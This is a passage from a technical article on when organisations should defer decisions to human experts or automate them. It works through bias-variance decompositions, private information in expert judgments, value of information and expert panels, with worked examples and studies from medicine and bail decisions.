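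Averaging experts' predictions doesn't always reduce the loss, even when the experts disagree. Absolute loss, for example, rises in a straight line on either side of the outcome, so averaging predictions that all fall on one side leaves the expected loss unchanged. Suppose the outcome is 1, 60% of experts predict 0 and 40% predict 1. A random expert has an expected absolute loss of 0.6, and the mean prediction of 0.4 is also off by 0.6.

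The median is a more natural summary under absolute loss, because it is the single value with the smallest average distance from all the answers. Here the median is 0, with a loss of 1, while a randomly chosen expert has an expected loss of only 0.6. A planner who scored the experts by their median would therefore overstate the loss of deferral. If a model predicted 0.2 for this case, its loss would be 0.8, and the planner would wrongly choose automation over deferral.

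Returning to the experts who answered 2, 4 and 9, the cost of their disagreement under absolute loss depends on where the truth lies.

| Outcome | Loss | Mean answer (5) | Random expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Squared | 0 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| 10 | Squared | 25 | 33.67 | 8.67 |
| 5 | Absolute | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 10 | Absolute | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the outcome is 5 days, some experts are too low and one is too high, so averaging cancels part of their error. When it is 10 days, they are all too low, so no errors cancel. Squared loss still adds a penalty in that case, because squaring gives an 8-day error much more weight than a 1-day error.

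Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives a more general treatment. It defines the "main prediction" as the single answer with the smallest average loss relative to all the predictions. This is the mean under squared loss, the median under absolute loss and the most common answer under 0–1 loss. Bias is the loss of the main prediction relative to the best possible prediction, and variance is the average loss of the individual predictions relative to the main one. Domingos wrote about models trained on different datasets, but the definitions also apply to a randomly chosen expert, as long as h and y are independent given x.

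Under squared loss, the expected loss is the sum of bias, variance and the unpredictable part of the outcome. Domingos shows that no such sum works for absolute loss and proves upper and lower bounds instead. If x determines the outcome, the expected loss lies between |bias − variance| and bias + variance. In the 60/40 example, the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.4, so the bounds are 0.6 and 1.4. The actual loss is 0.6, the lower bound, so disagreement lowers the loss relative to the median by as much as the bounds allow.

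The final version of Proposition 1 could be more general, since the same proof works for any strictly convex loss. One such loss is cross-entropy, which scores a probability forecast by −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 0.9 chance of having a disease and another gives 0.5. If the patient has it, the doctors' average loss is 0.399, and the loss of their mean forecast of 0.7 is 0.357. If the patient doesn't, the two losses are 1.498 and 1.204. A doctor picked at random therefore has a higher expected loss than the mean forecast in both cases, by 0.04 if the patient has the disease and by 0.29 if not.

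A penalty that doesn't depend on the outcome requires a different average. For this loss, Wood and colleagues use the normalised geometric mean, which multiplies the two doctors' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives a forecast of 0.75. A random doctor's expected loss is 0.112 higher than that forecast's loss, whether or not the patient has the disease.

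Squared loss and cross-entropy are both Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function at one point lies above its tangent at another. The function z² gives squared loss. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) splits the expected loss for this family exactly into noise, bias and variance, and *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) proves a similar result. The variance term is never negative, so disagreement always adds to the expected loss for this family, provided the planner compares a random expert with the appropriate average.

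### Answers that are either right or wrong

Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to 0–1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 and so isn't convex. Labels such as "melanoma" and "mole" also can't be averaged, so there may be no mean answer to compare the experts with. The natural substitute is the majority's answer, and whether disagreement then helps or hurts depends on whether the majority is right.

Suppose 60% of doctors would refer a patient and 40% would not. If the patient needs the referral, the majority's loss is 0 and a random doctor's expected loss is 0.4. If the patient doesn't need it, the majority's loss is 1 and a random doctor's expected loss is 0.6. Disagreement adds 0.4 to the expected loss in the first case and removes 0.4 in the second.

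Either error can lead a planner to the wrong choice. If the majority of doctors is always right by 60 to 40 on a group of cases and a model errs on 30% of them, a planner who judges doctors by their majority vote leaves these cases to doctors. But a random doctor errs 40% of the time, more often than the model. If the majority is instead always wrong by 60 to 40 and the model errs 80% of the time, the same planner automates the cases, although a random doctor would err only 60% of the time.

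When there are two possible answers, one formula covers all of these cases. Let e be the probability that the majority's answer is wrong and v the share of experts who disagree with it. A random expert gives the majority's answer with probability 1 − v and is then wrong with probability e. Otherwise the expert gives the other answer, which is wrong with probability 1 − e. The expected loss is therefore

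(1 − v) · e + v · (1 − e) = e + v · (1 − 2e)

The second term is the effect of disagreement. It is positive when e is below one half, zero when e is one half, and negative when e is above one half. This agrees with Domingos's theorem for two classes, in which variance adds to the loss when the main prediction is the best one and reduces it otherwise. Uncertain outcomes make the effect smaller. If the majority's answer is wrong 30% of the time and 40% of experts disagree with it, a random expert errs 46% of the time, so disagreement adds 16 percentage points to the error rate. It would add 40 if the majority were always right.

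Disagreement helps only to a limited extent under 0–1 loss. Since v can't be more than one half, a randomly chosen expert errs at least half the time on cases where the majority is wrong. Disagreement can make the experts at best as accurate as a coin toss on these cases, so deferring to them makes sense only if the model does even worse. The improvement comes from experts failing to agree on a wrong answer and requires no special insight from the minority.

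With more than two possible answers, disagreement helps even less, because someone who dissents from a wrong majority can also be wrong. Suppose a retina photograph is really grade 3, but 60% of doctors call it grade 2, 20% call it grade 3 and 20% call it grade 4. A doctor picked at random is wrong 80% of the time, compared with 60% if all the dissenters had chosen grade 3. Domingos concludes that tolerance for variance falls as the number of classes rises, other things being equal.

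The effect of disagreement also depends on how serious each error is. Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 5 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, and that 60% of doctors are wrong about a patient. If the patient is ill, following the majority gives a loss of 5 and following a random doctor gives an expected loss of 3, so disagreement lowers the loss by 2. If the patient is healthy, it lowers the loss by only 0.4. When 60% are right instead, the dissenting 40% add 2 to the expected loss for an ill patient and 0.4 for a healthy one. In screening, disagreement therefore matters most for ill patients, and whether it raises or lowers their expected loss depends on how often most doctors would miss the disease.

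The results for 0–1 loss are consistent with Proposition 1 because the two use different benchmarks. If yes-or-no answers are coded as 1 and 0, squared loss and 0–1 loss are identical for a single expert's answer.

| Doctors split 60/40 | Majority answer | Mean answer, squared loss | Random doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Majority wrong | 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Whichever answer is correct, a random doctor's expected squared loss is higher than the mean's by the variance, 0.24. But the mean is a number such as 0.6, which lies between the two answers, while an individual doctor or a majority vote must pick one. A planner who applies squared loss to the share of doctors choosing each answer will always underestimate the loss from deferral. A planner who keeps only the majority's answer may underestimate or overestimate it.

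Across a whole workload, the two effects of disagreement partly cancel. Suppose the majority is right on 90% of cases, with 10% of experts dissenting, and wrong on the other 10%, with 40% dissenting. Dissent in the first group adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average loss, and dissent in the second removes 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so a random expert errs on 15% of cases, compared with 10% for the majority.

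Domingos measured both effects for learning algorithms on 30 datasets, training each algorithm on 100 resampled versions of the training set. For decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, the reduction typically offset a large fraction of the increase. That result may not carry over to doctors. Resampling gives each tree different examples to learn from, but doctors who learned the same diagnostic rule may all make the same mistake. If nearly all of them agree on the wrong answer, v is close to zero in the cases where disagreement would have helped.

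## Noise and information in human variation

The variance penalty assumes that the expert's answer h and the outcome y are independent given x. Private information breaks that assumption because it makes experts' answers vary partly with the outcome. Deferral can then outperform automation even when expert variance is large, but only if the answers follow the outcome quite closely.

### The covariance rule

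Let μ_y be the mean outcome among cases with the same x (written ȳ earlier). The covariance Cov(h, y|x) measures how far answers and outcomes move together. To calculate it, multiply each answer's distance from μ_h by the outcome's distance from μ_y, then average the products. An expert's error has three parts:

h − y = (h − μ_h) − (y − μ_y) + (μ_h − μ_y)

Squaring this and averaging over cases with the same x gives

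E[(h − y)² | x] = (μ_h − μ_y)² + Var(h|x) + Var(y|x) − 2Cov(h, y|x)

The other cross terms average to zero. The model's expected loss is still (m − μ_y)² + Var(y|x), so Var(y|x) cancels and a human should take the case when

(m − μ_y)² > (μ_h − μ_y)² + Var(h|x) − 2Cov(h, y|x)

With zero covariance, this is the earlier rule for independent experts. If every expert always gave the mean answer μ_h, the last two terms would be zero. Variation therefore makes deferral better only when the covariance exceeds half the variance. For hospital stays, variation helps only if stays average more than half a day longer than usual for such a record when an expert predicts one day more than experts usually do.

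### A coin the expert can partly see

In this example, half the patients with the same record x are ill (y = 1) and half are healthy (y = 0). The model's best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared loss of 0.25. The expert answers 0 or 1 and is right with probability p, whether the patient is ill or healthy.

This expert answers 1 in half of cases whatever p is, so the variance of the expert's answers is always 0.25. The covariance is (2p − 1)/4, which grows with p. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, so the expected loss of deferral is 1 − p.

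| p | Covariance | Deferral | Model | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Deferral is better than full automation only if p exceeds 0.75, the point above which the covariance is more than half the variance. A planner who measured only the variance could not tell an expert who guesses from one who is always right.

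At p = 0.7 the expert has information the model lacks, but deferring to the expert still raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.30 because an answer of 0 or 1 overstates what the expert knows. Someone who heard the answer and knew the expert's record would predict 0.7 after a 1 and 0.3 after a 0, for an expected loss of 0.21. Deferral would have the same loss if the expert reported those probabilities directly. The variance of the expert's answers and their covariance with the outcome would then both be 0.04. The two are equal for any expert whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so variation in such an expert's answers always helps.

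The threshold of 0.75 is specific to squared loss. Under 0–1 loss, the model errs on half of these patients, so deferral is better when p exceeds 0.5.

### Several doctors, one patient

"Disagreement" usually refers to several doctors judging the same patient. That spread can't follow the outcome, because the outcome is the same for all of them. Any information is in how the doctors' average answer changes from one patient to the next, among patients with the same x. Write h̄ for the average answer that all the available doctors would give about one particular patient. If the clinic assigns doctors at random,

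Var(h|x) = Var(h̄|x) + (average spread of the doctors around h̄)

Cov(h, y|x) = Cov(h̄, y|x)

The spread of individual judgments around their mean, h̄, adds to the variance but not to the covariance. If one doctor in ten notices a symptom that the others miss, h̄ shifts slightly when the symptom is present. The information is in that shift, not in the disagreement, which is only a side effect of the other nine missing the symptom.

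The coin example with p = 0.7 fits two very different groups of doctors. In the first, seven of ten doctors are right about any given patient. Their average answer is 0.7 for ill patients and 0.3 for healthy ones, so of the 0.25 variance, 0.21 comes from disagreement over individual patients and 0.04 from differences between patients. In the second, all ten doctors agree about every patient and are wrong for 30% of patients, so none of the variance comes from disagreement. In both groups, the covariance is 0.10 and deferring to one doctor has an expected loss of 0.30. A clinic could tell the groups apart only by asking several doctors about the same patient.

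### Jensen's inequality in the experts' favour

Jensen's inequality also gives a reason to listen to experts. Suppose a user believes that a patient is ill with probability q. The best prediction under squared loss is q itself, with an expected loss of q(1 − q). This loss is concave in q, so its negative, the best value the user can attain, is convex. In the coin example, an expert with p = 0.7 moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3. These average to 0.5, because nobody can expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction. By Jensen's inequality, the average value after hearing the expert is at least as high as the value before. Here the expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

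The argument works for any loss function. The expected loss of a fixed prediction is linear in the user's belief, and a user who picks the best prediction for each belief gets the lowest value among these lines. An informative answer therefore can't raise expected loss for a user who knows how reliable the expert is, gets the answer for free and updates correctly, though real users often fail to update correctly.

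In the unfavourable argument, the prediction varies while the outcome stays fixed, and the organisation has to accept whichever prediction it happens to get. In the favourable argument, the belief about the outcome varies and the user chooses the prediction. The favourable argument supports consulting experts but not necessarily deferring to them, because under deferral nobody adjusts the expert's answer for its reliability.

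A single formula covers all three arrangements. Let the final prediction be μ_y + β(h − μ_h), where β is the weight on the expert's deviation from the average answer. Its expected loss is

Var(y|x) − 2β · Cov(h, y|x) + β² · Var(h|x)

A weight of 0 is full automation with a perfect model, and a weight of 1 is deferral to experts whose mean is correct. The loss is lowest at β = Cov(h, y|x)/Var(h|x), where it is Cov²/Var below that of the perfect model. Because the loss is a symmetric parabola in the weight, deferral beats automation only if the best weight is above one half, which explains the factor of one half. In the coin example with p = 0.7, the best weight is 0.4, so automation beats deferral. Consultation also gains from a negative covariance. An ideal user learns as much from an expert who is wrong 90% of the time as from one who is right 90% of the time, but deferring to the first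 would produce wrong decisions 90% of the time.

### What deferral leaves unused

In the four-label example by Pugnana and colleagues, no triage policy could be right more than half the time, while consultation was always right. Even with advance knowledge of whether the model or the expert would guess correctly, triage would be right only three quarters of the time, because both guess wrong in a quarter of cases.

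That example needs more than two labels. If the outcome, the expert's answer and the final decision are each 0 or 1, there are four ways to respond to the expert on a given x: always decide 0, always decide 1, repeat the expert's answer or reverse it. The first two are automation and the third is deferral. Reversal makes sense only if the expert is wrong more often than right on that x. Without such cases, the best triage policy for two labels does as well under 0–1 loss as the best consultation.

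This probably explains a disappointing result from Pugnana and colleagues. They used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians, to test decisions about whether a patient was healthy. They simulated an expert by drawing answers according to the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions. The combining model did no better than deferral when it received only the expert's verdict, healthy or not. When it received the four shares instead, its accuracy was up to about 5% higher than under deferral, with the expert consulted on 90% of images. Some of that gain may come from the extra opinions and not from the richer answer, because the shares summarise several physicians. The combination beat both the simulated expert and the model alone only when it consulted the expert on at least 95% of images.

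### Estimating information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits the variation in forecasts the same way. It defines information as the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and noise as the rest of the forecasts' variance. The condition that covariance exceed half the variance then means that information must exceed noise. In the coin example with p = 0.7, the variance of 0.25 consists of 0.10 information and 0.15 noise, so deferral loses.

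Their illustration is a forecaster who predicts whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should predict 0.25, for an expected squared loss of 0.1875. A forecaster who learns the first toss predicts 0 or 0.5. The variance of these predictions and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625, so there is no noise, and the loss falls to 0.125. Another forecaster hears about two tosses without realising that one of them is irrelevant, and predicts 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The information is still 0.0625, but the noise is 0.125. The loss rises to 0.25, which is worse than knowing nothing, even though this forecaster has learned something true about the outcome.

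Real forecasts are harder to split into bias, information and noise, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that an event happens when a hidden, normally distributed total of signals is above zero, and that each forecaster perceives a distorted version of this total. Bias is a shift in the average of what forecasters perceive. Information and noise are defined on the same hidden scale, where 1 is perfect information. The method also has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them and neither would show in the forecasts.

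They applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The estimates below are for forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probability forecasts. Superforecasters are the top 2% of each year's participants.

| Group | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
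| Untrained individuals | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Superforecasters | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

About 20% of the events happened, so a program that answered 0.2 to every question would have scored about 0.16. The untrained individuals did worse, although their forecasts contained some real information. Some of their extra error was bias, because they overestimated the chance of change, but noise was the larger problem. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each cut them by about a quarter. Training individuals in probability lowered their noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but left their information at 0.34.

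The superforecasters worked in teams and could see one another's forecasts, so their low noise is not due to individual skill alone. The noise term can also include anything else that the statistical model fails to describe. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, as one would expect if the spread of opinions about a single question carries no information.

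The main limitation of these estimates for decisions about deferral is that they don't hold x fixed. The information they measure covers everything the forecasters knew, including facts a program could have extracted from the same newspapers, so a high value doesn't show that people know anything a model lacks.

### Testing for private information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test that holds x fixed. The test pairs patients with identical x and swaps the doctor's two answers in each pair with probability one half. If the answers are unrelated to the outcome once x is known, a swap is as likely to reduce the loss as to increase it. The test repeats the random swapping many times and counts how often the swapped data have a loss as low as the real data. If that almost never happens, the doctor must be using information that x doesn't contain.

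They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, using as features the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. They treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. Doctors' decisions were correct for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted only patients with a score above 7 was correct for 79%. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the loss in 42 pairs and reduced it in only 2, which is very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001).

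The doctors' accuracy was low partly because they put more weight on not missing bad outcomes. They admitted 86% of patients and missed only about 1% of those who later had a bad outcome, while the more accurate rule missed 27%. The test also shows that private information exists, but not that there is much of it. The 42 and 2 pairs imply a covariance of about 0.02, a fifth of that in the coin example with p = 0.7. Whether information is private depends on which features the model uses. A doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the nine inputs leave out, but a model could also use this fact if the hospital recorded it.

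Exact matches are rare when x is an image. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah instead divide cases into groups within which no model in a chosen class makes predictions that correlate with the outcome, up to a small tolerance. If an expert's answers correlate with the outcome inside a group, they contain information that every model in the class misses. The paper proves that a linear regression of outcomes on the expert's answers within each group has a squared loss at least 4 · Cov² lower than any model in the class, up to the tolerance. This agrees with the gain of Cov²/Var above, since answers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4.

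In this second test, the expert may contribute skill rather than private information. In one of their experiments, eight algorithms and three radiologists looked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on the same 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists saw only what the algorithms received, so a better algorithm could in principle learn whatever the radiologists added. A hospital can close such a gap by improving the model, but a gap caused by a conversation with the patient will remain until someone records what the patient said.

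On 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported atelectasis. The radiologists' answers carried information about this group, since they correlated with the truth better than any algorithm's did, but under 0–1 loss there was almost nothing to gain from letting a radiologist decide these cases. The error rates that Alur and colleagues report imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right about 106. Deferring the whole group to one radiologist would have given 107, 97 or 107 correct answers, depending on the radiologist, because the radiologists correctly cleared some healthy patients but missed about as many ill ones, or more.

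The same paper describes a task in which people predicted from photographs whether groups had succeeded at an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, and the model was right 72.2% of the time. Within every subset of photographs that the models could not tell apart, the participants' answers still correlated with the outcome.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided the same emergency patients into seven such groups. The doctors' decisions again carried information within groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients lowered the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference well within the margin of error.

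Alur and colleagues also evaluated policies that, in each group, admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide. One hybrid policy left a single group to doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and 53.6% of those who didn't, whereas doctors deciding every case admitted 99.7% and 77.0%. A fully automated rule that admitted every patient with a score above 2 caught about 97% of those who needed admission and admitted about 57% of the others, measured on all 3,617 patients. The hybrid's advantage over this rule is small, and they selected the better policies using the same 724 patients on whom they measured performance. The hybrid also falls short of international guidelines, which recommend catching at least 99% of serious cases.

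All of these tests take the recorded outcome as the truth. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child-abuse hotline where that assumption is doubtful. Call workers decide whether a report deserves an investigation, while the models learn to predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. If a worker correctly flags a child at risk and the family then gets other help, the decision looks wrong in the data, so real information can appear as noise.

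De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training the model on the experts' decisions where experts consistently agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that observed data alone can't rule this out. Low variance among experts shows that their decisions contain little noise, but it isn't evidence that those decisions contain information.

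### Information that changes no decision

Under squared loss, every change in belief is useful because the best prediction changes with it. But many organisations can only choose among a few actions, such as treating a patient or not. Suppose that in the coin example the hospital earns 5 for treating an ill patient, 1 for leaving a healthy one untreated and nothing for an error. It should then treat whenever the probability of illness exceeds 1/6. An expert with p = 0.7 moves that probability to 0.7 or 0.3, both above 1/6. The hospital should therefore treat the patient whatever the expert says, so the answer has no value. Deferring to the expert would lower the average reward from 2.5 to 2.1. The expert becomes useful only when p exceeds 5/6, because an answer of "healthy" then lowers the probability of illness below 1/6.

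Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a general measure called boundary regret. It is the expected reward the organisation would forgo by keeping the model's action after hearing the expert:

boundary regret = (reward of the best action after hearing h) − (reward of the model's action after hearing h)

They prove that the value of consulting an expert equals the average boundary regret over the answers the expert might give. The proof uses the fact that the possible beliefs after hearing the expert average to the belief before. The model's action therefore has the same expected reward whether or not anyone asks, and all of the value comes from answers that make another action better. If no answer would change the action, consultation has no value, however much it improves the predictions. For p = 0.9 in the example above, an answer of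 "healthy" lowers the probability of illness to 0.1. Treating then has an expected reward of 0.5 and not treating has 0.9, so the regret from treating is 0.4. The expert gives that answer half the time, so the value of consultation is 0.2.

The identity is a form of a classical result in value-of-information theory. Shah and colleagues use it to measure how much radiologists add to an image model. They used 500 X-rays and paired each of five radiologists with each of five chest conditions, making 25 pairs. For each radiologist, they treated the majority vote of the other four as the truth. Knowing the radiologist's answer substantially improved the model's predictions, lowering log-loss (the cross-entropy score described earlier) by 0.387 on average. They then calculated boundary regret under three sets of rewards, keeping the model, radiologists and images the same.

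| Reward for correct answers | Threshold for acting | Correlation of predictive gain with boundary regret | Most disputed tenth of cases with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | +0.477 | 11.2% |
| 5 times higher for disease | 1/6 | −0.051 | 28.3% |
| 5 times higher for no disease | 5/6 | −0.112 | 97.4% |

With equal rewards, the radiologist tended to change the decision in the same cases where they improved the prediction. With a threshold of 5/6, this relationship disappeared. In 18 of the 25 pairs, no answer changed the best action on any image. Even among the tenth of cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most, 97.4% had zero boundary regret. If a hospital with those priorities sent its most disputed images to radiologists, nearly all the time they spent on those images would be wasted.

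The predictive gain of 0.387 may somewhat overstate what the radiologists know about disease, because the "truth" consisted of other radiologists' opinions. A radiologist's answer is a good guide to what colleagues will say, even when they are all wrong. This affects the estimate of the radiologists' knowledge more than the contrast between the three rewards, which all use the same data.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the measure helps decide which cases to review. With equal rewards and enough radiologist time for 10% of images, choosing cases by predicted boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088, compared with 0.074 for choosing the cases closest to the decision threshold and 0.046 for choosing those where the radiologist would improve the prediction most. With a threshold of 5/6, none of these methods raised the average reward by more than about 0.003.

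The choice of cases depended heavily on the rewards. When the researchers selected cases using equal rewards but scored the results with disease weighted five times as heavily, they chose none of the images in the correct selection at any review budget up to 20%. In all of these tests, the action for a reviewed image was the best one given both the model's prediction and the radiologist's answer, so the gains come from consulting the radiologist rather than deferring to them.

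## Asking several experts, or the right one

In most of the comparisons so far, each deferred case went to one expert drawn at random. An organisation can do better by asking several experts and averaging their answers, which reduces the errors they don't share. It can also predict which expert will do best on a case and send it to that person, which makes use of lasting differences in skill.

### How much a panel reduces the variance

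Suppose k experts judge the same case. Each answer has variance V = Var(h|x), and any two answers have correlation ρ given x. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[k · V + k(k − 1) · ρV] / k² = V · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding experts shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/k but does not reduce ρ. Experts' errors are correlated when, for example, the experts trained at the same hospital or are all misled by the same shadow on an X-ray. Averaging also does not remove the bias they share.

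Suppose the model's squared loss on a group of cases is 0.04 above that of the best possible prediction from x. The experts' mean answer has a squared bias of 0.01, and V is 0.06. The table gives the panel's excess loss, which can be compared with the model's 0.04. The last column adds a fee of 0.004 per expert.

| Experts | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | Independent, with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
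| 1 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.047 |

One independent expert does worse than the model, two match it and three beat it. When the correlation between experts is ρ = 0.4, it takes seven to beat the model. At ρ = 0.5, the loss of a panel with k experts is 0.04 + 0.03/k, so no panel beats the model, however large.

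Fees can make a panel worse than the model even when the experts are independent. Going from k to k + 1 experts lowers the loss by V(1 − ρ)/(k(k + 1)), which here is 0.03 for the second expert, 0.01 for the third, 0.005 for the fourth and 0.003 for the fifth. With a fee of 0.004 per expert, the best panel has four members, but its loss plus fees come to 0.041, slightly worse than the model's total.

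If the experts have private information, averaging their answers preserves it, because the average has the same covariance with the outcome as a single answer. In the coin example with p = 0.7, deferring to one doctor had an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the model. If 70% of a large pool of doctors are right about every patient, ρ is 0.16 and averaging two answers lowers the loss to 0.195, below the model's. If all the doctors agree about every patient and are wrong about 30% of them, ρ is 1 and the loss stays at 0.30 however many doctors are asked.

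Panels that have to give a yes-or-no answer usually vote, which can make them less accurate than a single member. If three doctors each have an independent 40% chance of being right about a patient, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. If that chance is 70%, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

### Pooled diagnoses

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, measured the value of extra opinions on 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each participant ranked possible diagnoses. The researchers merged the lists, weighting the nth diagnosis on each by 1/n, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top three.

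Individuals were right on 62.5% of cases. Pairs did 12.5 percentage points better, groups of five 17.8 points better and groups of nine 23.0 points better. Adding a second person therefore gave 54% of the gain from a group of nine, close to the 56% that the panel formula predicts for squared loss at any ρ below 1. Later members added more than the formula predicts, but accuracy on ranked lists need not follow a formula for squared loss.

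Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added language models to such groups. They used 2,133 cases from the same platform and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians. Four of the five models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one physician still raised the accuracy of every model, and of all five combined.

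The physician helped because people and models tend to miss different diagnoses. Depending on the model, it left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians listed it in about 51% of all cases, so they did worse on the cases a model missed, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. But the models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

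The gains are probably smaller in a hospital today. The platform's editors may have favoured cases with teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard their improvements as an upper bound for clinical practice. A physician's help raised accuracy least for the best model, and current models are much stronger. The combined groups also used a physician's answer on every case, so this is evidence for consultation.

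### Stopping when the answer is clear

Many cases don't need the whole panel. Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors. If the first two agree, the third can't change the majority. The first two agree on 68% of cases, so a clinic that asks the third only when they disagree needs an average of 2.32 opinions per case. It gets the same answers as a vote of all three, which is right 89.6% of the time.

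Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*. The algorithm asks two experts, calculates the probability that the leading answer is right, and asks more experts until that probability passes a threshold. If two doctors, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.8, agree, the probability is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. On three datasets, the algorithm reached similar accuracy with up to 50% fewer opinions than a version without this stopping rule.

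The 0.94 figure assumes the doctors' errors are independent. If the two doctors always made the same mistakes, their agreement would add no information and the probability would still be 0.8. The algorithm also has no correct answers to check against, so it estimates each expert's accuracy from the panel's conclusions. Experts who share a mistake will raise one another's estimated accuracy, and the algorithm may stop consulting experts early and accept a wrong answer.

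### Choosing the better expert

Choosing an expert takes only one opinion per case, but the organisation has to know who is good at what. Suppose the model's expected loss on some group of cases is 0.04, one expert's is 0.02 and another's is 0.10. If the expert is chosen at random, the expected loss is 0.06, so the model should keep these cases. Sending them all to the better expert gives 0.02, half the model's loss. The best policy is to find the expert with the lowest expected loss on x and defer to that expert if that loss is below the model's.

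The organisation doesn't have to pick the better expert every time. If it does so with probability q, the expected loss is 0.10 − 0.08q, which is below the model's when q exceeds 0.75. A wider spread in skill doesn't help an organisation that can't predict which expert will do better. If the two experts' losses were 0 and 0.12, random assignment would still give an expected loss of 0.06.

Averaging the two experts' answers is a possible fallback when nobody knows which expert is better. If the losses of 0.02 and 0.10 come entirely from independent errors that average to zero, the mean of the two answers has a loss of (0.02 + 0.10)/4 = 0.03. This is lower than the model's loss, but it takes two opinions and is worse than asking the better expert alone.

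An expert's specialty may be a poor guide to their accuracy. On 166 cases in the study by Barnett and colleagues, specialists working in their own field were right 66.3% of the time and non-specialists 63.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. A second opinion improved accuracy far more, with pairs of non-specialists right 77.7% of the time.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found large differences in skill among judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it, which they did in 18% of cases. The law gave them the narrow aim of releasing most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates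 and new arrests.

A strict judge and a lenient one may predict misconduct equally well but release different numbers of people. The researchers therefore compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share.

That comparison needs outcomes nobody observed, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. The researchers could estimate them because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each of several risk scores. Without the near-random assignment, the data would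 have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

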